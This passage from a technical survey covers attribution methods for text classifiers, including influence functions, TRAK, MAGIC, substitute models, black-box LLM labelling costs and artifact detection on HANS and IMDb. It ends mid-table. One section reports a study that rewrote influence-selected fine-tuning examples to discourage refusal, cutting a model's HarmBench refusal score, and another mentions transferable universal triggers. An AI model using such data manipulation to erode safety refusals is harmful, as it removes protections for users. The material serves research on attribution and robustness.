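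A simple case shows why the two can disagree. Take the five reviews containing "mediocre", four negative and one positive, and suppose training stops early, with the estimated share of negative reviews at 0.7 instead of 0.8. If a developer deletes one negative review and continues training, the estimate rises to 0.75. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have taken the estimate to 0.8 with all five reviews, but it makes the deleted review appear to have lowered the estimate. With λ at zero, the PBRF gives 0.625, a fall of 0.075, and the influence function estimates a fall of 0.06, so both correctly show that deleting a negative review lowers the estimate.

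Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two measure different things. Retraining may start from new random weights, has no damping, and continues training an unfinished network. The other two are real errors, caused by treating a curved function as straight and by solving the equations approximately. For most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts. The table shows how well the influence function's estimates correlated with each quantity for networks trained on handwritten digits.

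| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is good evidence against the charge that the calculation is fragile. Bae and colleagues also argue that the PBRF is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, which seems right. But the first two columns matter to a developer who wants to know what a classifier would do if it had been trained without a certain review. The scores were close to useless for that purpose on these networks, even though they approximate the PBRF accurately.

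### Forecasts for many training sets

A single deletion is a noisy test, so researchers now mostly use the linear datamodeling score, which checks many forecasts together. Park and colleagues define it for a text x as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for x.
3. Forecast each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
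4. Compute the rank correlation between the forecasts and the real outputs.

The result for a whole test set is the average over its texts. A reliable figure takes between 100 and 500 retrained networks.

The linear datamodeling score can be perfect even when the forecasts get the size of a change wrong, as the five reviews show. The influence function gives each negative review +0.04 and the positive one −0.16. For subsets of three reviews, the forecasts are therefore −0.08 with the positive review and 0.12 without it, while the real estimates are 0.67 and 1. The score is 1 because the order is right, but the forecast gap between the two kinds of subset is 0.20 and the real gap is 0.33. The score also tests only random subsets, whereas developers usually delete examples for a reason, often several similar ones at once. Adding up separate influence scores is least reliable when the examples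 can substitute for each other.

Park and colleagues computed the score for a BERT text classifier that decides whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK did almost as well as datamodels, while estimates based on the influence function did much worse. Similarity between the network's representations of two texts did not give meaningful predictions. The comparison puts the influence function at a slight disadvantage because the researchers applied it only to the last layer, but it is the best available evidence on how these methods rank for a text classifier.

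All of these forecasts concern the average network that a training procedure would produce. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask instead how one particular network would have turned out with different data. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that identical data always produces an identical network. Training is then one long calculation, and the chain rule gives the derivative of its output with respect to the weight given to each training example. MAGIC computes this derivative by working from the last training step to the first, reloading the saved parameters and adding up each example's effect. This gives the exact influence function without approximating the Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

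MAGIC's forecasts were far better than those of earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The older methods, TRAK and an influence function with EK-FAC curvature, scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma. Part of the gap arises because TRAK isn't designed to forecast a single training run. MAGIC's forecasts were also about the right size, unlike those of the older methods.

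MAGIC has three drawbacks. Its forecasts get worse as more data is dropped, because it still extrapolates in a straight line. Explaining each prediction takes three to five times as long as training the network, so the method is better suited to investigating one important mistake than a thousand. It also works only if the result changes smoothly when an example's weight changes slightly, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the partly trained network as the starting point usually fixes this, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

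They tested no text classifier. Fine-tuning Gemma is fairly similar to fine-tuning BERT, though, so there is reason to expect good forecasts there too.

Replaying training exactly also lets researchers test single examples again. In tests on language models, Deng and colleagues skipped one example in one training step and kept everything else the same. At the lowest step sizes tested, their formula for the AdamW training algorithm gave a rank correlation between forecast and real effects of 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. A formula that assumes plain gradient descent gave 0.48 and 0.33. With steps 12 times as large, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.67 to 0.28. A developer who wants trustworthy scores should therefore record how the classifier was trained, including the step size.

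### Models that generate text

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is rarely possible, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores are useful for practical tasks. It compared gradient methods with two simple searches, one for shared words (BM25) and one for similar representations. The table shows some of the results, with the best gradient method in the last column.

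| Task and measure | BM25 | Similar representations | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for exam questions: accuracy (60.2% with random data) | 59.5% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| Finding toxic training examples: ranking quality, at most 1 | not tested | 0.989 | 0.627 |
| The same, with safe replies to toxic requests mixed in | not tested | 0.585 | 0.442 |
| Tracing a fact, model with 1 billion parameters: share of sources in the top 50 | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.500 |
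| Tracing a fact, model with 8 billion parameters: share of sources in the top 50 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

The first three rows are weak evidence about causes, because a search can find toxic texts by their toxic wording, whether or not they changed the model. Tracing facts is closer to this section's question. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the source texts with wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that the model learned a false fact and shared words were less useful for finding its source. Gradient methods then had a clear advantage in the smaller model, but the advantage disappeared in the larger one on this measure.

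Yu and colleagues identified one reason why gradient methods miss the sources of a fact. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the model has learned a training text well and p is 0.99, this factor multiplies the text's score by 0.01. The researchers trained a language model on invented facts. As they raised the number of texts stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share of those texts that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

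Removing the factor improved the results of a retraining test on an older benchmark for all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times. Text classifiers usually train with the same loss, so a review that the classifier has learned thoroughly will also get a score near zero. That score may correctly predict the effect of deleting only this review, since others like it would remain, but it makes the review hard to find as a source.

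In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to look for fine-tuning examples that strengthen or weaken a language model's habit of declining unanswerable questions. They deleted these examples, counted them twice or rewrote their replies, changing 2.5% of the data each time, then retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order. Across four models, deleting and double-counting had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting had strong effects in both directions, and they were larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

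They repeated the experiment on one model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Expected to strengthen refusal | Expected to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
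| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Influence scores are supposed to predict the results in the first two rows, but they failed to. Deleting the examples that should have strengthened refusal hurt the score less than deleting random ones, and counting them twice lowered it. The last row shows that the method had still found examples relevant to refusal. However, about half of the drop in that row came from the new replies alone, since rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.631.

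These findings look worse than those of Han and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Han and colleagues chose a separate set of examples for each prediction, deleted four times as large a share of the data and measured the classifier's confidence, which can reflect small changes. Luo and colleagues chose one set for a general behaviour and counted refusals, which change only when the model's whole reply does and are harder to predict than a classifier's probability for one text.

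### Agreement between methods

The choice of method matters because different methods can rank the same training examples differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on five text-generation tasks and seven language models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Agreement was often high within a family and low between families. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation, and this held across models of different sizes and makers.

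The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when embeddings were paired with shared words.

Some gradient methods did well on this test even though their full rankings had almost no correlation on average with those of the influence function. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree about pairs of texts but disagree about the overall order. However, their test fits a separate weight for each prediction, and the weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as a perfect predictor. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero could also mean that two methods give similar rankings for some predictions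 and reversed rankings for the rest. If so, a developer who swapped one method for the other would sometimes mistake training examples that oppose a prediction for ones that support it.

The methods may agree more on classifiers. Schoenegger and Roth compare their results with an earlier study of BERT models by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which found high correlations between some gradient methods and the influence function, but only modest ones between gradient and similarity methods. Neither study can show which method is right, because both compare rankings without retraining the model.

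For a classifier of BERT's size, a developer can check a list of influential examples directly by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining with several random seeds. The developer can then compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random examples with the same labels.

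## How much access to the model does each method need?

Checking influence scores by retraining requires the training data and the means to train the classifier again. Many people who want an explanation have neither. A shop that pays another company to sort its reviews may see only the labels, and few of the methods described so far work from labels alone.

### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

Strictly defined, a model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs. A looser definition also allows methods that use gradients, as long as they work for any model that has them. Wallace and colleagues used the looser definition when they called gradient-based methods model-agnostic. Choudhary and colleagues define the term strictly, as treating any model as a black box, but their table of methods lists gradient-based ones as model-agnostic.

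Someone who chooses a method by this label can therefore find that it doesn't work on their classifier. A decision tree has no useful gradients because its output changes in jumps, and a company that returns only its model's answers doesn't provide gradients either. Even methods with similar names can differ. For example, Choudhary and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as the model-agnostic version of SHAP and DeepSHAP as a version for particular kinds of model.

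| Method | What the classifier must provide | Training data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Labels | No | No |
| Leave-one-out, input reduction, LIME, KernelSHAP | Probabilities | No | No |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradients | No | No |
| Universal triggers | Gradients for the search, labels for testing | No | No |
| Similar representations | Internal representations | Yes | No |
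| Representer points | Inputs to the last layer | Yes | Last layer, in some cases |
| Influence function | Parameters and gradients | Yes | No |
| TracIn | Gradients at saved checkpoints | Yes | No |
| TRAK | Gradients | Yes | Several times |
| MAGIC | Gradients through the whole training run | Yes | An exact replay |
| Leave-one-out retraining, datamodels | Outputs of the retrained models | Yes | Many times |

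LIME and KernelSHAP can also run on labels if the developer counts "negative" as 1 and "positive" as 0, but they then miss any change in probability that doesn't change the label. For example, if deleting a word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.51, leave-one-out gives the word a score of 0.39 with probabilities and 0 with labels. Anchors work equally well with labels alone, because their precision depends only on labels.

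A developer without access to a model's gradients can still use a universal trigger found on another model, since both the 2019 SNLI triggers and Song and colleagues' natural-sounding triggers also worked on classifiers that weren't used to find them. Influence scores are harder to reuse, because they depend on how a particular kind of model learns from particular data.

### Influence scores from a substitute model

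Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested what an outsider can do without access to the trained model. They distinguish five settings:

1. The outsider knows the type of architecture and can send the model queries.
2. The outsider knows the type of architecture but can't send queries.
3. The outsider can send queries but doesn't know the architecture.
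4. The outsider has neither.
5. The outsider knows the full design but lacks the computing power to train the model.

All five assume that the outsider has the complete training set. The first four train a substitute model on that data, compute TRAK scores on it, and use the scores to forecast how the real model's outputs would change with different training data. They measure success with the linear datamodeling score, using 50 retrained copies of the real model.

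Their most detailed test used ResNet-9, an image network with connections that skip layers, trained to tell cats from dogs. The last column of the table gives the results when they also trained the substitute to imitate the real model's answers, a technique called distillation.

| Substitute | Size relative to the real model | Score | Score with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
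| Wider layers | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Narrower layers | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| More blocks per layer | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Network without skip connections | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

A substitute from the same architecture family as the real model can still work poorly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that same-family substitutes work and mismatched ones fail, but when the real model was a ResNet, ResNet-18 did worse as a substitute than a simple network of another type. Similarly, when the real model was a six-layer music generator, a substitute of the same design scored 0.458 and a three-layer one 0.448, but a nine-layer one scored only 0.287. An outsider who knows only that a classifier is "a transformer" could easily choose a poor substitute.

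Query access barely helped. Distillation brought the substitutes' answers closer to the real model's, but it didn't bring their influence scores closer. Two models can give the same answers and still have different gradients, as the two versions of the toy formula did.

A substitute can be much smaller than the real model if its design is close enough. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) computed TRAK scores on image networks that differed in width. Substitutes up to 1,000 times smaller than the real network lowered the score only from 0.21 to 0.19. The paper also trained small and large language models on ten different collections of text. A model that used 175 times less computation than the large one generally responded to changes in the data in much the same way. At 370 times less, the match became poor on two of six tests.

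More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues got better-than-chance forecasts from TRAK scores computed on networks with random parameters. They also computed scores on GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles. These scores forecast the fine-tuned model's behaviour slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model itself (0.182 against 0.161). Zhang and colleagues suggest that even an untrained model's gradients point in directions that reduce the loss.

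This is useful for choosing training data before training on it. It is less satisfying as an explanation, because scores from a model that has never seen the data can't reflect anything learned from that data. They may mostly measure which texts resemble each other. Both scores being compared are also low, so both forecasts are weak.

None of these experiments used a text classifier, and Zhang and colleagues tested clearly mismatched designs only on images. In related work on language models, Luo and colleagues ranked the same fine-tuning examples by their influence on four models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Two OLMo2 models of different sizes shared 41.5% of their 1,600 most supportive examples, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. But between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples that most opposed this tendency in Gemma3-4B were among the most supportive in the other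 three models. So a substitute model from another family can give the wrong direction for an example's influence, as well as the wrong size.

### Asking a language model for a label

Many developers now classify texts by sending them to a commercial language model with an instruction such as "Label this review positive or negative". They pay per token, and the newest models return an answer without probabilities.

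The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building on such models, lists log probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and later, along with temperature, which developers used to lower to make answers more repeatable. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, describes the log-probability field as "always empty". A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. A developer who wants probabilities may have to choose an older model or run an open one.

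If a model doesn't return probabilities, a developer has to estimate them by running the same prompt many times. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so comparing one answer before a change with one after it shows little. Its method replaces a word with its nearest neighbours in meaning, collects many answers to the original and changed prompts, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

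Replacing a word with a close neighbour can hide its importance. If a classifier treats "bad" and "awful" alike, swapping one for the other won't change the prediction, even if "bad" decided the label. Deleting the word is a better test of whether the prediction depended on it.

Classifier outputs are easier to compare than longer answers because counting labels is enough. If 90 of 100 answers are "negative", the estimated probability of that label is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. For longer answers, Rauba and colleagues have to measure how similar two answers are in meaning, and the choice of measure can distort the result. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* rejects one common measure for its version of LIME, partly because it would give LIME an unfair advantage in the evaluation.

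### The price of an explanation

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions with LIME would cost over $100. The estimate assumes 1,000 altered prompts per prediction, or 50,000 calls in total. At that cost, each call would use about 800 input tokens.

Current top models cost more. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and it always reasons before answering. If each call used 800 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the 50 explanations would cost about $520, or $10.40 each. Explanations often aren't urgent, so accepting slower responses may reduce the price. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering 30% off requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

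The lack of probabilities also changes which method is cheapest. With 100 repeats of each version, leave-one-out needs 30,100 calls for a 300-word review instead of 301, which would cost about $313 at the same prices. Each word's score would still have a standard error of about 0.04 when the probabilities are near 0.9. LIME doesn't need repeats, because every sample provides information about every word. If it deletes each word from half of 1,000 samples and weights the samples equally, the standard error is at most about 0.03. LIME's default weighting makes the error somewhat larger, but LIME is still much better value.

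Liu and colleagues reduce the cost by explaining a cheap model instead of the expensive one. The developer first tests the cheap model on a sample of up to 50 texts. The cheap model passes if its explanations predict the expensive model's answers to altered texts at least 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. The developer then uses it only for texts where both models choose the same label. For GPT-4o labelling the sentiment of film-review sentences, this cut the cost of LIME by a factor of about 9 on average, and by up to 14 when the cheap model ran on the developer's own computer. For exam questions, the factors were 3.4 and 5.6.

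An explanation can meet the 90% threshold without identifying a single word. For random deletions from the toy review, an explanation that always predicts "negative" is right 75% of the time. For a review that keeps its label in nine out of ten random deletions, always predicting that label would be right 90% of the time. A developer should compare a substitute's explanations with this baseline before relying on them.

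Anchors still work in principle, but randomness in the model's answers can keep them from reaching the usual 0.95 precision. For example, if the model gives a review the same label only 94% of the time, even an anchor containing every word of the review falls short. Taking the majority label from several answers would fix this, but each variation of the review would then require several calls to the model.

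A developer can use universal triggers found on an open model, but the successful transfers mentioned above were between purpose-built classifiers. The developer therefore needs to test each trigger on the prompted model, which takes only ordinary calls.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Besides the review, a prompted classifier's input contains an instruction and often a few labelled examples, either of which can change the predicted label. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) distinguishes what a language model learns in training from "in-context learning", which takes place through the prompt.

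For the purpose of explanation, labelled examples in a prompt are input, even though they look like training data. Removing one changes no parameters, so testing its effect takes another call to the model instead of another training run. The methods for scoring words can therefore score whole examples too.

Liu and colleagues tested this by adding misleading examples to a sentiment prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. They then removed every example with a negative score. Accuracy rose to 94.2% with scores computed on GPT-4o and 94.0% with scores from a substitute, compared with 87.1% after random deletions. This is better evidence for the substitute than the 90% threshold, because it shows that the scores identified examples that lowered accuracy.

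In another test, they used the scores to discard as many examples as possible while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, they could discard 75.5% with GPT-4o's own scores and 70.1% with the substitute's. They could discard 58.8% even at random, so many of the examples were unnecessary.

Attributing a label to the instruction is harder, because a model without an instruction may not classify the text at all. A developer has to replace the instruction instead of deleting it, so the score depends on the replacement. Suppose the model labels the toy review "negative" in 90 of 100 answers when the instruction is "Label this review positive or negative", and in 40 of 100 when it is "Label this review negative only if the writer hated the film". The 50-point difference measures the effect of using the first wording instead of the second, not the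 effect of having an instruction.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses replacements in a similar way. It computes Shapley values for whole blocks of a prompt, such as the information about energy prices. Each block contains either the value being studied or an average one. Using blocks also keeps the number of combinations small. A prompt with two possible wordings of the instruction and four examples that can each be included or left out has 32 combinations. Getting 100 answers to each takes 3,200 calls, which cost about $33 at the prices above.

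### Which training examples, if nobody outside has them?

Outsiders can't say which training examples caused a closed commercial model's label, because they don't have the training data that every training-example method in the table needs. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary may show what kinds of text a company used, but outsiders can't use it to score a single document's effect on a label.

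Access is less of a problem for open models with published training data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library that applies influence methods to very large language models and their training data. The library includes the first open-source version of MAGIC.

Developers who fine-tune a commercial model on their own labelled reviews have partial access. They have those reviews but not the model's original training data, and they can pay to fine-tune again without some of the reviews. They could use an open model to rank the reviews and choose which to remove. Since they probably don't know the commercial model's design, that ranking is a guess until a new fine-tuning run confirms it.

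## Do the three kinds of explanation agree about the same classifier?

A developer who has both a classifier and its training data can get all three kinds of explanation for the same prediction. There is some reason to expect the explanations to agree, because the methods share much of their mathematics. In their paper on unified attribution, Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for scoring words and those for scoring training examples use the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they vary.

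| Technique | Applied to words | Applied to training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average over all subsets | Shapley values | Data Shapley |
| Take a gradient | Plain gradient, gradient times input | Product of two examples' gradients |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn |
| Fit a line to random removals | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK |

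Data Shapley averages a training example's effect over every order in which the examples could be added to the training set. In the earlier example of five reviews containing "mediocre", four negative and one positive, suppose the estimated share of negative reviews is 0.5 before any training. Each negative review then gets a value of +0.164 and the positive one gets −0.357. The five values add up to 0.3, the change from 0.5 to the final estimate of 0.8, just as the Shapley values of words add up to the change in probability. Leave-one-out gives each negative review +0.05 and the positive one −0.20, so its values add up to 0.

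Methods that use the same technique share its weaknesses, such as leave-one-out's trouble with items that can replace each other. But two methods in the same row may give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when different kinds of attribution support or contradict each other. Their scheme also has no category for decision triggers.

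Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) prove a more exact result in *ExPLAIND*. A trained network's output equals its output before training plus separate contributions from every training example, parameter and training step, and a term for the routine shrinking of weights. With a fine enough calculation, this sum reproduced every decision of three small networks. But it doesn't divide the output among the input words, so it can't show whether word scores and influence scores agree.

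### Two training sets, one classifier

The two-word classifier, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for "negative", shows that correct explanations can differ. Suppose the learning algorithm treats the two words as a single feature and sets each probability to the share of negative reviews in the training data. In one training set, ten reviews contain "bad", nine of them negative, and none contains "mediocre". In another, the counts for the two words are swapped. If a fifth of the remaining reviews in each set are negative, both sets produce the same classifier.

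The explanations based on words are therefore the same for both training sets. For "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad", each of the two important words has a Shapley value of 0.35, and both are universal triggers. The influential training examples, however, are completely different. With the first set, only the ten "bad" reviews affect the output of 0.9. Removing a negative review lowers it to 0.89, and removing the positive review raises it to 1. With the second set, the ten "mediocre" reviews have these effects instead.

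In the first case, both explanations are accurate even though "mediocre" scores 0.35 and appears in no training review. An important word need not appear in the influential reviews, so disagreement between these two kinds of explanation is weaker evidence of an error than disagreement between two methods that measure the same thing.

### Removing a word and ranking the examples again

Han and colleagues compared word scores, computed as gradient times input, with influence scores on their BERT classifiers for sentiment and inference. In their first experiment, they looked up the training examples that contained a given word from the test text and had the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, examples containing the most supportive word generally had more influence than examples containing the other words they tried. In inference, the trend was the opposite.

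The second experiment removed one word from the test text and ranked all 10,000 training examples again. The table shows what share of the top ten examples (the top 0.1%) stayed the same.

| Word removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected that removing the word that most supported a prediction would change the list of influential training examples the most, because it should make the classifier less sure and might change the label. That happened in sentiment analysis, but in natural language inference, removing the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list more. They concluded that explanations based on input words and on training examples are consistent for sentiment but could differ greatly for inference.

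The table supports the milder conclusion that the two methods largely agreed about which words mattered but, in inference, disagreed about the direction. In both tasks, removing a word with an extreme score changed the list more than removing one with a middling score. The word scores may be at fault for the disagreement, because gradient times input did poorly when Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT.

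Changed labels could also explain some of the low overlap. With two labels, examples that support one label oppose the other, so a text whose label changes gets a nearly reversed ranking and an overlap close to zero. If removing supposedly opposing words often changed the label, those words had actually been supporting the prediction. With only 30 pairs in the inference test, a few label changes would noticeably lower the average overlap.

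Words shared between reviews may also explain the agreement on sentiment. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* cites a finding that shared tokens are the best indicator of high influence in small language models. If the same is true of small classifiers, deleting an important word from a review would reduce the influence of training reviews that contain it.

### One pair of sentences, explained both ways

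The 30 inference pairs came from HANS, the word-overlap test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built in 2019. It has 30,000 sentence pairs in 30 categories. Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on ordinary inference data, and all four predicted "entailment" far too often.

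In one HANS pair, the first sentence is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The classifier correctly predicted entailment. A word-score explanation marks the most supportive and most opposing words in the two sentences. But "manager", "secretary" and "encouraged" appear in both, so marking any of them can't show whether the classifier processed the passive voice correctly or just relied on the repeated words.

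The influential training examples are more revealing. One of the pairs that most supported the prediction is the sentence "Because you're having fun" repeated. Another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", labelled as entailment although the meaning is doubtful. The pairs that counted most against the prediction also share many words, including one in which John says that something "might be" and then that it "might be the case". None of these examples is about managers or secretaries. Han and colleagues suspected that the classifier had relied on word overlap to reach the right answer.

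A more systematic test plotted the word overlap between the two sentences in each training pair against the pair's influence score and fitted a curve with a squared term. A large positive coefficient on that term means that the sentences in the most influential pairs, whether supporting or opposing the prediction, tend to share many words. The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the classifier labelled as entailment, about five times the 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs.

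Han and colleagues also negated the second sentence in HANS pairs, for instance changing "saw the professor" to "did not see the professor". The overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They took this to mean that two artifacts were competing.

Another possible explanation is that influential examples tend to resemble the test text, whether or not the classifier uses the resemblance. When the classifier labelled HANS pairs as non-entailment, the coefficient for overlap was 0.00330, almost the same as for entailment. So overlap was about as common among the influential examples even when the classifier's label went against the shortcut. Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the classifier used it.

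In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on controlled versions of their data and examined the training examples that three influence methods ranked highest. These examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A developer who looks for an artifact only in the top-ranked examples could therefore miss it.

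### Highlighting words inside the training examples

Reading influential examples is slow, and the reader has to guess what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed a hybrid called training-feature attribution, which highlights the words that made a training example influential. If I(x, z) is the influence of training example z on the prediction for text x, the basic version scores token j of z by

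score(zⱼ) = ∇ⱼ I(x, z)

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to that token's embedding. This is the plain gradient method with an influence score in place of a probability.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows that the division is exact for a linear model. Suppose a regression learns to count negative words. Nine training reviews contain only "bad" and have a target of 1, while a tenth contains both "bad" and "mediocre" and has a target of 2. For a new review containing only "mediocre", the regression correctly predicts 1. The tenth review contributes 2 to this prediction, and the other nine contribute −0.11 each because they show that "bad" accounts for part of the tenth review's target. Within the tenth review, "mediocre" contributes 2.22 and "bad" contributes −0.22. An influence score would identify the tenth review but not which of its words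 mattered.

For a neural network, the scores are only estimates. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used them in three ways. First, they showed people the influential examples with the words highlighted. Second, they counted which words were most often the top word in an influential example. Third, without using gradients, they trained a logistic regression to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words, then listed the words with the largest weights.

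They tested the method on the ratings that some IMDb reviews contain. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and explained its predictions for 100 others that all contained a rating. The classifier used the ratings to some extent. Removing them changed 9% of its predicted labels, and replacing them with the most misleading rating changed 38%. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. "Influence" is a variant that corrects for examples with a large effect on almost every prediction, and "similarity" compares the network's internal representations.

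| How the method ranked words | Ratings found |
|---|---|
| Gradient on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Influence alone | 0% |
| Influence, then gradient | 98% |
| Influence, then integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influence, then logistic regression | 48% |
| Similarity, then gradient | 84% |
| Similarity, then integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity, then logistic regression | 99% |

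The 0% for influence alone makes the method look worse than it is. Pezeshkpour and colleagues got a list of words from it by giving every word in an influential review the same importance and counting the words, so common words such as "the" would fill the list. The gradient's 64% may also be too low, because they averaged the entries of each token's gradient, which works much less well for BERT than taking the gradient's length.

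The six combinations also varied widely in how well they worked. Two did worse than integrated gradients alone, and a developer looking for an unknown artifact couldn't tell in advance which would work. The best one didn't use an estimate of influence. It found words typical of the reviews that the network represents most similarly to the test review, which is useful for spotting a pattern but gives little evidence of which reviews caused the prediction.

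### A pattern that no single word can show

In HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlights on a HANS pair can't separate overlapping words from others. Highlights on training pairs can show this difference, because ordinary second sentences contain some words that the first one lacks.

For HANS pairs that a BERT classifier had wrongly labelled as entailment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the top word in an influential training pair appeared in both of its sentences. It did in 80.9% of cases with similarity and integrated gradients, and in 71.6% with similarity and the gradient. With influence instead of similarity, the figures were 39.5% and 37.9%, not far above the 32.0% for influence without highlighting. They report no figure for similarity without highlighting. The higher percentages may therefore come mostly from choosing training pairs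 that share many words, where almost any highlighted word would appear in both sentences.

They also searched for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, reading the influential examples revealed no obvious artifacts. The combined method, applied to misclassified tweets, returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking these tokens changed the predicted label of between 5.0% and 33.3% of the tweets that contained them, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This confirms that the classifier uses the tokens, but not that they are all artifacts. "White trash" is an insult, so both words can be fair evidence that a tweet is offensive.

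On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, the combined method revealed a pattern in the wording. For a question asking whether veterinary science is "the same as" veterinary medicine, the most influential training example asked whether one kind of basil was the same as another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then rewrote such questions to ask whether X is "different from" Y, which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the classifier's answers changed. This test gives better evidence of a fault than the influential examples alone, because it checks what the classifier does.

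### Nine people look for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether their method helps people. They altered IMDb reviews so that certain words predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. In one version, positive training reviews contained one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious". The other versions used first names and pronouns. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning each did three tasks, with a different kind of explanation and a different kind of planted word in each. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and could test the classifier on their own texts.

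| Explanation | Planted words found | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
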